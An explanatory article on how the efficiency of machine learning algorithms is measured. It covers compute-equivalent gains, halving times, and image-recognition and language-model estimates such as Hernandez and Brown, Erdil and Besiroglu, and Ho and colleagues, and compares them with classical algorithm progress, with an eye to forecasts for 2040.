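# How fast machine learning algorithms become more efficient, and what that supports about gains by 2040

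## What efficiency means for a learning algorithm and how it is measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns those examples into behaviour. Its efficiency is how well the resulting program performs relative to the computation and data used to train it. Researchers have been improving this efficiency for decades. Measuring the improvement takes care because performance has no natural unit and "efficiency" can refer to the use of several different resources.

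### Training, computation and loss

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple arithmetic units. The connections between the units have adjustable strengths, known as weights or parameters. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeated correction, in which the algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes a mistake so that it does better. In pre-training, the first and longest phase, a language model practices predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Post-training then adapts the model with smaller, more targeted datasets or with rewards for good answers. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference, and it uses computation every time.

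The unit for all this computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip.) For a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule that needs only two quantities:

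training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much again, 4N. Hence 6N per token. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, and D has to count every token processed, so text that goes through the network twice counts twice. In designs that switch on only part of the network for each token, N means the active part.

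Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, so the approximation gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts the true figure at 5.76 × 10²³, about 14 percent higher. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and processed 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the same approximation. The two models therefore took about the same compute to train, but Chinchilla was clearly better. This is a simple example of an efficiency gain, because the improvement came from dividing the compute differently between model size and data.

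"Better" can mean a higher score on some test, but in research it most often means a lower loss. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of an even choice among about seven tokens. The loss cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. Two models' losses are comparable only if both were tested on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

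A scaling law is a curve of loss against size, data or compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, L∞ is the floor below which the loss cannot go, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. If one subtracts the floor and plots what remains on logarithmic axes, the result is close to a straight line with slope −α. It is a regularity that holds over the range somebody has tested, with no theorem to guarantee it beyond that range.

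Because the exponent α is small, a modest improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor and found an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by only 11 percent. On their curve, a new technique that cuts the loss by 5 percent is equivalent to using 2.8 times the compute. This conversion depends heavily on the fit, though. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 for small modern transformers after subtracting a floor of 1.9. On that curve, cutting the part of the loss above the floor by 5 percent is equivalent to using only 1.7 times the compute. Much of the disagreement over how fast algorithms improve comes from fitting choices like these.

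### The compute-equivalent gain

A five-point gain on a mathematics test and a 5 percent reduction in loss have no common unit, so in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring every improvement in units of training compute. Researchers train one model the old way and another with the new technique, both with compute C. They then estimate C′, the compute the old way would have needed to match the second model's performance. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. Both models have to be trained as well as their budgets allow, or the ratio will include gains that better planning of the baseline would have produced without the new technique.

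On the plot of loss against compute, an efficiency gain shifts the whole curve to the left. Suppose the old method needs 1 × 10²² FLOP to reach some loss and a new one needs 2 × 10²¹. The gain is 10²² / (2 × 10²¹) = 5. A developer who still uses 10²² FLOP now gets a model that would have taken 5 × 10²² FLOP with the old method, assuming the factor is still 5 at that larger scale. Some gains change with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C.

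Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain. In the example, 10²² actual FLOP are 5 × 10²² effective FLOP, measured in units of the old method. The idea goes back to the OpenAI study *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown asked how much computation it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012, with more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that", until they matched the models of 2018. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in that time, and they estimated a 25-fold algorithmic gain, so effective compute had risen 7.5 million-fold. This part of their work is speculative, as they acknowledged, because the 25-fold estimate came from image recognition, while the largest runs were mostly for other tasks.

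A gain is always relative to a reference method and a measure of performance. In an extreme case, Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions, but they found no gain on many standard language tests. The gain is undefined if the old method stops improving before it reaches the new method's level, because no amount of compute would close the gap.

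### Four costs that can move separately

Compute efficiency is how many FLOP training takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Sample efficiency is how much data or experience training takes to reach that level. Inference efficiency is how many resources it takes to run the trained model. Wall-clock speed is how long training or producing an answer takes on real machines. People regularly quote a figure for one of these as if it covered the others.

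Compute efficiency can rise while sample efficiency falls. Hernandez and Brown compared image classifiers by the training each needed to match AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in the field in 2012. MobileNet got there with 11 times less computation than AlexNet, and ShuffleNet, which took the record from it, with 21 times less. But MobileNet needed 8.2 times fewer passes over the training images and ShuffleNet only 3.8 times fewer. The new record-holder was the slower learner per image and won because each image cost it so little. (These were repeated passes over one set of pictures, so the count measures experience, not distinct images.)

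Improving sample efficiency can require more compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models reach a given loss with fewer tokens. If a model with twice the parameters needs 60 percent of the text, then by the 6ND rule its training takes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times the computation, and running it takes twice as much. That may still be worthwhile where text is scarce and chips are plentiful.

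The computation needed to run a model depends mostly on its size, at about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, therefore needs roughly a quarter of the computation per token. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects billions of queries can instead train a smaller model on far more text. Reaching the same loss this way takes more data and computation in training, but the company makes up for the extra computation by using less on each answer.

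Davidson and colleagues describe a technique that makes the opposite trade. The model writes 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem, and a second model picks the best. The gain on a mathematics benchmark was more than 26, and the technique used only about 0.05 percent of the original training compute. However, each answer took 200 times as much compute to produce. Counting only training compute would make this look like a very large advance in efficiency.

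FlashAttention is the standard example of a gain in wall-clock speed. It organises one step of the transformer's arithmetic so that the chip spends less time moving numbers in and out of memory. Gundlach and colleagues note that it saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. A developer can also speed up training by using more computation. Processing more text in parallel before each adjustment of the weights reduces the number of sequential adjustments, so training finishes sooner, but past a certain batch size it takes more FLOP in total to reach the same loss.

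*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post whose author says they have no experience training language models, discusses how easily the four get mixed up. It compares three published rates that seem to confirm one another independently, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first two refer to training, but the third refers to the cost of running models of a given quality, which can fall for different reasons.

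The post also describes how a gain can be counted twice. Suppose a laboratory's chips work at 60 percent of their rated speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 percent until engineers bring it back to 60. Anyone who counts the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and then multiplies it by the growth in the number of chips, rated at the old 60 percent, has counted the recovery twice. This is a good reason to measure algorithmic progress in FLOP rather than in hours or dollars.

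### Turning gains into rates

Authors report the speed of progress either as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half, or as a factor per year. ("Doubling time of efficiency" is the same number as the halving time.) With h for the halving time in months,

yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

and in the other direction h = 12 / log₂(yearly factor). The 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers is thus 1.68× a year, and the 8 months that is the most quoted figure for language models is 2.83×. A claim of 3× a year means a halving time of 7.6 months, and 10× a year means 3.6.

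| Halving time | Factor per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.00 | about 1,050,000 |
| 8 months | 2.83 | about 33,000 |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 1,024 |
| 16 months | 1.68 | about 180 |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 32 |

Anyone who forecasts what AI will be able to do in 2040 has to estimate effective compute by multiplying a guess about hardware and spending by a guess about algorithms. Over the fourteen years from late 2026, a halving time of 8 months compounds to an efficiency gain of about two million times, and one of 16 months to about 1,400 times. Getting the rate wrong, or using a rate for the wrong quantity, therefore affects the forecast more than nearly anything else in it.

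### What a rate of progress refers to

Most measured rates describe catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to match what an existing model can already do. Frontier progress is the improvement in what the largest budgets can achieve, beyond what any existing model can do. Catch-up progress is easier to observe, since one can wait for a model using less compute to reach the same performance. Measuring frontier progress requires an estimate of how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new performance. This usually means extending the old method's scaling curve well past its last data point, because nobody will pay to train an obsolete design at that size.

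The two can diverge in either direction. Hernandez and Brown thought their method missed most of the progress, because the largest reductions in computation often come before a capability first appears. Their example was AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go. Merely scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing algorithm, to do the same might have taken a thousand times as much computation. Measuring how much less computation later programs needed to match AlphaGo would not capture that reduction.

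Distillation, by contrast, makes it easier to catch up with existing models but not to surpass them. It trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold gain in catch-up efficiency if the compute used to train the teacher is excluded, as is usual. But if nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation will not make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP more capable than the best existing one.

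The essay also distinguishes software progress from algorithmic progress. Software progress is any fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data. Algorithmic progress, strictly, is only the part due to algorithms, though much of the literature uses the term for the whole. In Hernandez and Brown's comparison, every classifier was trained on the same images, so better data could not have contributed to the gain and the distinction hardly matters. But nearly every language model is trained on a different body of text, so a rate estimated by comparing language models includes any gains from choosing better text.

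## The older trends: image recognition and classical algorithms

Image recognition gave forecasters the first rate of algorithmic progress they could extrapolate. Hernandez and Brown measured a halving time of 16 months on ImageNet, the usual test, in which a program sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Their figure became a common starting point for long-range forecasts. Because their study was small and covered only one task, this section compares it with a second estimate for ImageNet and with the much longer record of algorithms outside machine learning.

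### Matching AlexNet with less computation

Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 later networks, most of which they retrained from open-source code. They counted how many passes over the 1.28 million training photographs each network needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which meant having the correct label among the network's five best guesses for 79.1 percent of test pictures. They then multiplied the passes by the number of photographs and the FLOP per photograph to get the training compute. AlexNet took 90 passes and about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took 4 passes and 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 44 times less compute.

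Some of the later networks were worse by this measure. VGG-11 needed 38 percent more computation than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although it went on to surpass it. The halving time comes only from the networks that set a new record. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, published the records with their dates, from which one can work out the pace of each step:

| Record-holder | Date | Reduction relative to AlexNet | Halving time since the previous record |
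|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3× | 13 months |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11× | 23 months |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21× | 3 months |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25× | 47 months |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 44× | 13 months |

The average therefore depends on when it is calculated. The same method would have given a halving time since AlexNet of about 28 months in March 2017 and 14 months in July 2017.

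The measured gain also depends on details of the training. The standard recipe cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) tenfold after 30 passes through the data, and many networks overtook AlexNet at pass 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a gradual one for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold with little effect on final accuracy. AlexNet had come within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the halving time about 17 months. On the other hand, the AlexNet code that Hernandez and Brown used chose better starting weights than the original, which made the old network look more efficient than it had been.

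The 44-fold figure covers only the final training run. EfficientNet came out of an architecture search, in which a program tries many candidate designs, and the figure excludes the computation spent on that search.

For other tasks, Hernandez and Brown could compare only pairs of systems, and efficiency improved faster. The transformer matched a three-year-older translation system with 61 times less training compute, a halving time of 6 months. A Go program matched its predecessor one year later with 8 times less compute. They cautioned that the Go result came largely from one research group improving its own system over a short time, rather than from a whole field working for seven years.

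### How the target affects the rate

AlexNet's accuracy is low by later standards, and a low target can hide progress. ResNet-50 is much larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet, and when Hernandez and Brown shrank it, it reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less computation than at full size. Networks built for high accuracy therefore look less efficient at a low target than they are. Better algorithms also help less when the target is easy, because an old design can reach it with some extra computation. But a low target can also make progress look greater than it is, if the reductions in computation do not carry over to larger networks. MobileNet was designed for phones, and its efficiency at AlexNet's accuracy is weak evidence of how much computation a much higher accuracy would require.

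A target near the best accuracy yet achieved creates a different problem, because when older designs cannot reach it, almost all of the improvement seems to come from algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60 percent accuracy (counting only the network's first guess), 6.7 months for 80 percent, 5.4 months for 84 percent and 0.7 months for 88 percent. The last figure, about three weeks, should not be extrapolated.

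Hernandez and Brown had also checked whether the choice of accuracy target mattered. With ResNet-50's accuracy as a second target, they found a halving time of 17 months, close to the 16 months for their first target, though the 17-month figure is based on only two networks. This is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates, which also change little between 60 and 80 percent accuracy. Most of the tenfold variation in their estimates comes from the last step, from 84 to 88 percent.

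### A fit to many networks

Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate avoids choosing a target. They collected more than a hundred networks from published papers, with the accuracy, year, training compute and number of training pictures of each, and fitted the formula

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₀ + a₁ × (year − 2012) + a₂ × ln(compute)

D = b₀ + b₁ × (year − 2012) + b₂ × ln(data)

Here P is the share of test pictures that the network gets right on its first guess. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent and a shortage of either compute or data limits it. Doubling the compute adds a₂ × ln 2 to C. Better algorithms add the same amount in (a₂/a₁) × ln 2 years, which is the halving time. The fitted values, a₁ = 0.159 and a₂ = 0.154, give 0.67 years, or eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on randomly resampled versions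 of their data and reported the mean halving time, 8.95 months.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.6 to 25.4 months, which includes 16 months, so the two estimates may not disagree. The formula also assumes a constant rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu had too few networks, most of them from the later years, to estimate the rate year by year, and they warned readers not to conclude that progress had been steady.

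Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons why their figure is shorter than 16 months. One is AlexNet's low accuracy, but this cannot explain the whole difference, because their estimate is under eight months even for a 60 percent target, which is slightly below AlexNet's level. The other is that Hernandez and Brown ran old networks on modern software libraries, which let the old networks benefit from later improvements. This reason is weaker than it seems, because Hernandez and Brown measured compute in FLOP, not hours. A faster library could affect Erdil and Besiroglu's data only where they inferred a network's compute from the hours its chips had run. Better starting weights for the old networks, like those in the AlexNet code, are a more plausible source of bias.

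The fit attributes nearly all algorithmic progress to better use of compute. Its estimate of how far better algorithms reduced the need for data is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The fit also suggests that algorithms contributed less as budgets grew. They account for 71 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a network from the middle of the period, but only 25 percent of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L, half of which came from extra compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) later applied a similar method to language models.

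### Algorithms outside machine learning

Progress is often easier to define in the rest of computer science. A sorting algorithm either sorts the list or fails, and one can work out how its number of steps grows with the length of the list. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used this growth rate to survey the whole field. They took the important problems from 57 textbooks and traced the algorithms for each through more than 1,137 research papers. This gave them 113 families, each a set of algorithms for the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the growth rate in the worst case.

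The value of such an improvement depends on the size of the problem. If one algorithm takes about n² steps for n items and a better one takes n × log₂ n, the gain is about 100-fold for a thousand items and 50,000-fold for a million. Sherry and Thompson therefore calculated the yearly rates for three sizes:

| Number of items | Median family's improvement per year | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
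|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

An algorithm family can improve much faster or slower than the median. Just under half improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. In most of these fast-improving families, the first algorithm took exponentially many steps, too many to handle even a modest input, until somebody found one whose number of steps grows far more slowly with input size.

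Even in the successful families, the gains came in bursts. One textbook problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the first solution, in 1977, took about n³ steps. Later solutions took about n² steps, then n × log n, and finally, in 1982, n. For a million numbers that is a trillionfold gain, or 93 percent a year averaged over the period to 2019, but all of it came in the first five years. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because any algorithm has to read each number at least once.

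Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, took a different approach and found similar unevenness. She gathered test results, competition records and published estimates for logic solvers, chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. The logic solvers work on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of determining whether some combination of true and false values makes a formula true. Grace compared 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011. The best solving time fell by an average of 19 percent a year, with annual falls of 13 percent in the first two years and 36 percent in the next two. Some problems took almost as long as before, others took a tiny fraction of the time, and a few took two to ten times longer. Hard problems improved most, by 24 percent a year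 for those that had needed more than 100 seconds, compared with 9 percent for those that had needed less than one second.

Chess programs gained about 50 points a year fairly smoothly for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Then nearly all the progress after 2006 came in a single jump in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka appeared. Grace could not isolate the contribution of algorithms to progress in factoring. The factoring record grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, but the computing time behind the records had also risen about ten-thousandfold since 1990.

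### The pace of hardware

Algorithmic progress is usually compared with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over the seven years in which Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold gain from algorithms, Moore's law would give an 11-fold gain. Outside machine learning, the gains from algorithms and hardware are closer. Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware in many of the domains she studied. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, the median algorithm family outpaces hardware only for problems with more than about a trillion items.

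Researchers can also compare the contributions of algorithms and hardware by running old software on new computers and new software on old ones. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) did this with SAT solvers and computers twenty years apart, and found that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a similar experiment on optimisation software between 2001 and 2020. Computers became about 20 times faster, while algorithms became 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs, a harder type of problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. They also cite a study of computer chess in which hardware explained about twice as much of the progress as software.

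Whether algorithms have improved faster than hardware can depend on how hardware is measured. Hernandez and Brown examined a series of mixed-integer solvers whose speed on fixed machines rose 500,000-fold in about twenty years, compared with 1,500-fold for Moore's law. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a similar software gain of 780,000-fold from 1991 to 2015, but a hardware gain of 570,000-fold from 1993 to 2015. Algorithms gained more than 300 times as much as hardware in the first comparison, but only about as much in the second. The hardware figures probably differ because Moore's law describes a single chip, while a whole computer can also gain speed by using more chips.

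### From the old series to later machine learning

The mixed-integer series was the best case for extrapolation in classical computing. It doubled every 13 months with few interruptions, partly because it averaged over 1,892 problems of varying difficulty, so a jump on one problem made little difference to the average. It still contained large steps. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes one new version that was almost ten times faster than the last because its programmers had finally used a backlog of existing theory. Gains of that kind can end once the backlog is used up. Extrapolating the 13-month doubling from 2001 to 2020 gives a gain of nearly 200,000-fold, but the experiment with exchanged machines found about 50-fold. The series and the experiment used different sets of problems, so the real slowdown may be smaller, but the 50-fold gain implies a doubling time of about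 40 months rather than 13.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the solvers' progress to decades of small improvements, with no single technique responsible. Hernandez and Brown similarly credited progress in image classifiers to at least five separate ideas. When a field improves through many independent ideas, its average rate of progress is steadier than when it depends on a single discovery. That makes the average a better guide to the next few years, although it doesn't show how many ideas remain.

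For some classical problems, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can take fewer steps than the best known one. Sherry and Thompson offer this as one explanation for the decline in discoveries after the 1970s, a decade in which researchers improved 34 percent of the known algorithm families. No such proof exists for recognising pictures or predicting text, so machine learning may have far more room for improvement than sorting does, but nobody can calculate how much. Sherry and Thompson also left out algorithms that give approximate answers, as neural networks do, so their results don't show that machine learning has a one-in-two chance of stalling.

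The choice of fields biases most of these averages upwards. Grace took her physics figures from a report that argued for funding large simulations, and advised treating many of her estimates as optimistic. The mixed-integer series came from the head of a company that sells optimisation software. Hernandez and Brown chose tasks with heavy investment and widely acknowledged progress, and expected similar rates only for similar tasks. Sherry and Thompson drew their problems from textbooks instead of success stories, and found that nearly half of the algorithm families had hardly improved.

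Apart from the problem of selection, Grace's own treatment of machine learning erred in the other direction, by understating progress. She reported "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy" over recent decades, and quoted an expert who expected language and vision software to level off well below human ability. AlexNet had already won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 25 percent for its rivals, and Grace noted that progress on some vision tasks had sped up. AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a summary of the study, later added that machine learning had moved faster since. Grace recognised that measuring progress in percentage points was part of the problem. A gain of one point matters more at 90 percent accuracy than at 30, so usefulness can grow faster and faster even as gains in accuracy slow.

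*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests why hardware and algorithms so often improve at similar rates. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which need too much computing power to test until computers improve. The post predicted that algorithms for parallel hardware, which was still getting faster, would keep improving at their old rate. If the explanation is right, past gains in algorithms depended partly on the growth of computing power, and extrapolating them to 2040 assumes that researchers will continue to get more of it.

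## Statistical estimates from catalogues of language models

Hernandez and Brown could retrain old image classifiers to see how much compute each one needed. Doing the same with large language models would cost far too much, so most estimates come from catalogues that list the release date, training compute and test results of models that companies and universities have already trained. Researchers use these to try to infer how much of the improvement came from something other than extra compute. Some fit a formula that relates performance to compute and date. Others choose a level of performance and track the smallest amount of compute that any model has needed to reach it. Their central estimates of the efficiency gain range from about 3× to 60× a year.

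### A scaling law with time in it

The eight-month halving time for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and seven co-authors. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss due to limited data. This law describes a single training method, so it has no place for better algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and their co-authors made room for them by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially over time:

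N_eff = N × e^(a × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the date of the model in years, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better algorithms make each parameter and each token count for more. If b is 0.7, a model trained on one billion tokens does as well as a model from the year before trained on two billion. With the effective quantities in place, the scaling law becomes

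L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

where α_year = a × α and β_year = b × β. Fitting the formula means finding the constants that best reproduce the losses in the catalogue.

The halving time follows from those constants. Effective data double when e^(b × t) = 2, which takes

T_D = (β / β_year) × ln 2

years. In the same way, effective parameters double in T_N = (α / α_year) × ln 2 years. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two growth rates add up:

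1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, the halving time for compute would be 8 months. Each rate is a ratio between the effect of a year's progress and the effect of more parameters or data, so an error in estimating either effect distorts the result.

The catalogue began with more than 400 models from about 200 papers, including 25 models the team tested themselves. The team measured performance by perplexity on three standard collections of text, two of them taken from Wikipedia. They had all the numbers the formula requires for 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023. They then removed about 50 of these by keeping at most three models from any one paper, so that a paper with many variants of one design would not have too much weight.

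They tried some 90 versions of the formula and judged each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version accounts for about 91 percent of the variation in the held-out losses. It omits the floor E because the data were too noisy to estimate it. It gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. When they pooled the ten best versions, the median was 7.8 months and the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months. Some versions let the exponents change over time, so that better algorithms would steepen the scaling curve instead of shifting it. These predicted the losses almost as well, so one cannot tell from the catalogue which kind of progress took place.

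Published intervals for this result differ. The preprint's summary gives 5 to 14 months at 95 percent confidence. The version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, keeps the eight-month estimate but gives an interval of 2 to 22 months at 90 percent. Ho's February 2026 review of the field for Epoch AI lists the result as 3× a year with a 95 percent interval of 1.5× to 64×, which he attributes to updated data. In months, that is about 2 to 20½, nearly the same as the NeurIPS interval but at a higher confidence level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement at roughly 2–6× a year, which corresponds to the preprint's interval, the narrowest of these, and is more precise than the later calculations support.

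Extrapolating the trend over the whole period implies that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. By the paper's own account, no comparison in the catalogue shows a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. Few people trained early designs with large amounts of compute, so such a comparison could hardly exist. Without one, the figure depends on the assumption that improvements help equally at every scale, which is probably untrue of some of them.

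The overall rate is also better established than the contribution of each source. The preferred fit attributes most of the gain to better use of data rather than of parameters, but Ho reports in the Epoch AI review that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this. The team also tested whether the pace had changed by fitting separate rates before and after a chosen year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was usually slight for the other cut-off years they tried, and they did not regard this as strong evidence that progress had sped up. When they added a separate term for the transformer, they estimated that its arrival was worth a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, or nearly two years of average progress, although the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

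### Who gets the credit, compute or algorithms?

The formula makes algorithmic quality depend only on the date, which implies that every laboratory in a given year is equally good at training models, from the largest company to a university group. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) worked out what happens to the estimates if laboratories differ in skill and choose how much data and compute to use based on how good their methods are.

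If the laboratories with the largest datasets also have the best methods, their models have a low loss for both reasons. The formula does not account for differences in methods between laboratories, so fitting it would attribute their effect to data. That would overstate the value of data, leave less improvement to attribute to the passage of time, and make the estimated rate of progress too low. The estimate would be too high if better methods went with smaller datasets.

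Whitfill could not say which case is more common. Companies that know how to handle enormous datasets probably also know more about algorithms. But a company whose methods already produce the best model from a modest dataset has little reason to pay for more data. To see how large the error might be, he took the real dates and dataset sizes from the catalogue and invented the hidden differences in quality. He set true progress at 45 percent a year. The fit gave 16.5 percent when quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much he let quality vary between laboratories, so they show only that the error could be large.

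He also made a rough estimate of the error in the actual result. In experiments that keep the training method fixed, the exponent β, which describes how quickly loss falls with more data, is about 0.37. The fit to the catalogue gives about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, a β that is nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. The corrected halving time would be about six years instead of eight months, and efficiency would improve by only 12 percent a year. Whitfill describes this as very much a first-pass argument. Ho, whose estimate is at issue, called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his review.

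At least part of the ninefold gap has a less damaging explanation. The experimental exponent comes from a formula with a floor on the loss, and the preferred fit to the catalogue has no floor. If the loss is 3 and the floor is 2, only a third of the loss can shrink, so fitting a formula without a floor will give only about a third of the true exponent and about a third of the true effect of time. Dividing β_year by β cancels the two errors, so the estimated rate hardly changes. The catalogue's models also differ in scale from those in the experiments, which is the 2024 paper's own explanation for the small exponent. So the comparison of exponents doesn't establish that progress was nine times slower, although the confounding behind Whitfill's objection is real and could bias the estimate in either direction.

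### Measuring the effect of compute within a family

Companies often release families of models that differ in size but share the same data and training method. If a larger model in a family does better, the extra compute is responsible. Two later estimates measure the effect of compute within such families before comparing models from different years. This removes the confounding from the measurement of compute's effect, where Whitfill found it most harmful.

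Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also wanted a better measure of performance than perplexity on Wikipedia. Ho had told MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, that the earlier method did not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Tests of those skills rarely last long, because within a year or two the best models get nearly everything right. The new study therefore combined 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale with the formula

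score = σ(s × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, s controls how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image recognition. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50 percent. Because many models have taken several of the tests, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if they have no test in common. The original GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

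Capability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute F, so Ho and colleagues wrote

C = k × ln(F) + q

where q stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. From three families of Llama, a series of models from Meta, they got an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate q for every model, and among models at the frontier of capability it rose by 0.297 a year. To raise capability by the same amount through compute alone, one would have to increase ln(F) by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, which means multiplying the compute by e^1.77, or about 6. Their central estimate is therefore 6× a year.

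The result is extremely sensitive to k because k is a divisor in the exponent. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 gives an efficiency gain of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20×. The confidence intervals for the three families together span 1× to 50×. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Each family contributes four models, so the estimated effect of compute for the entire catalogue depends on twelve models.

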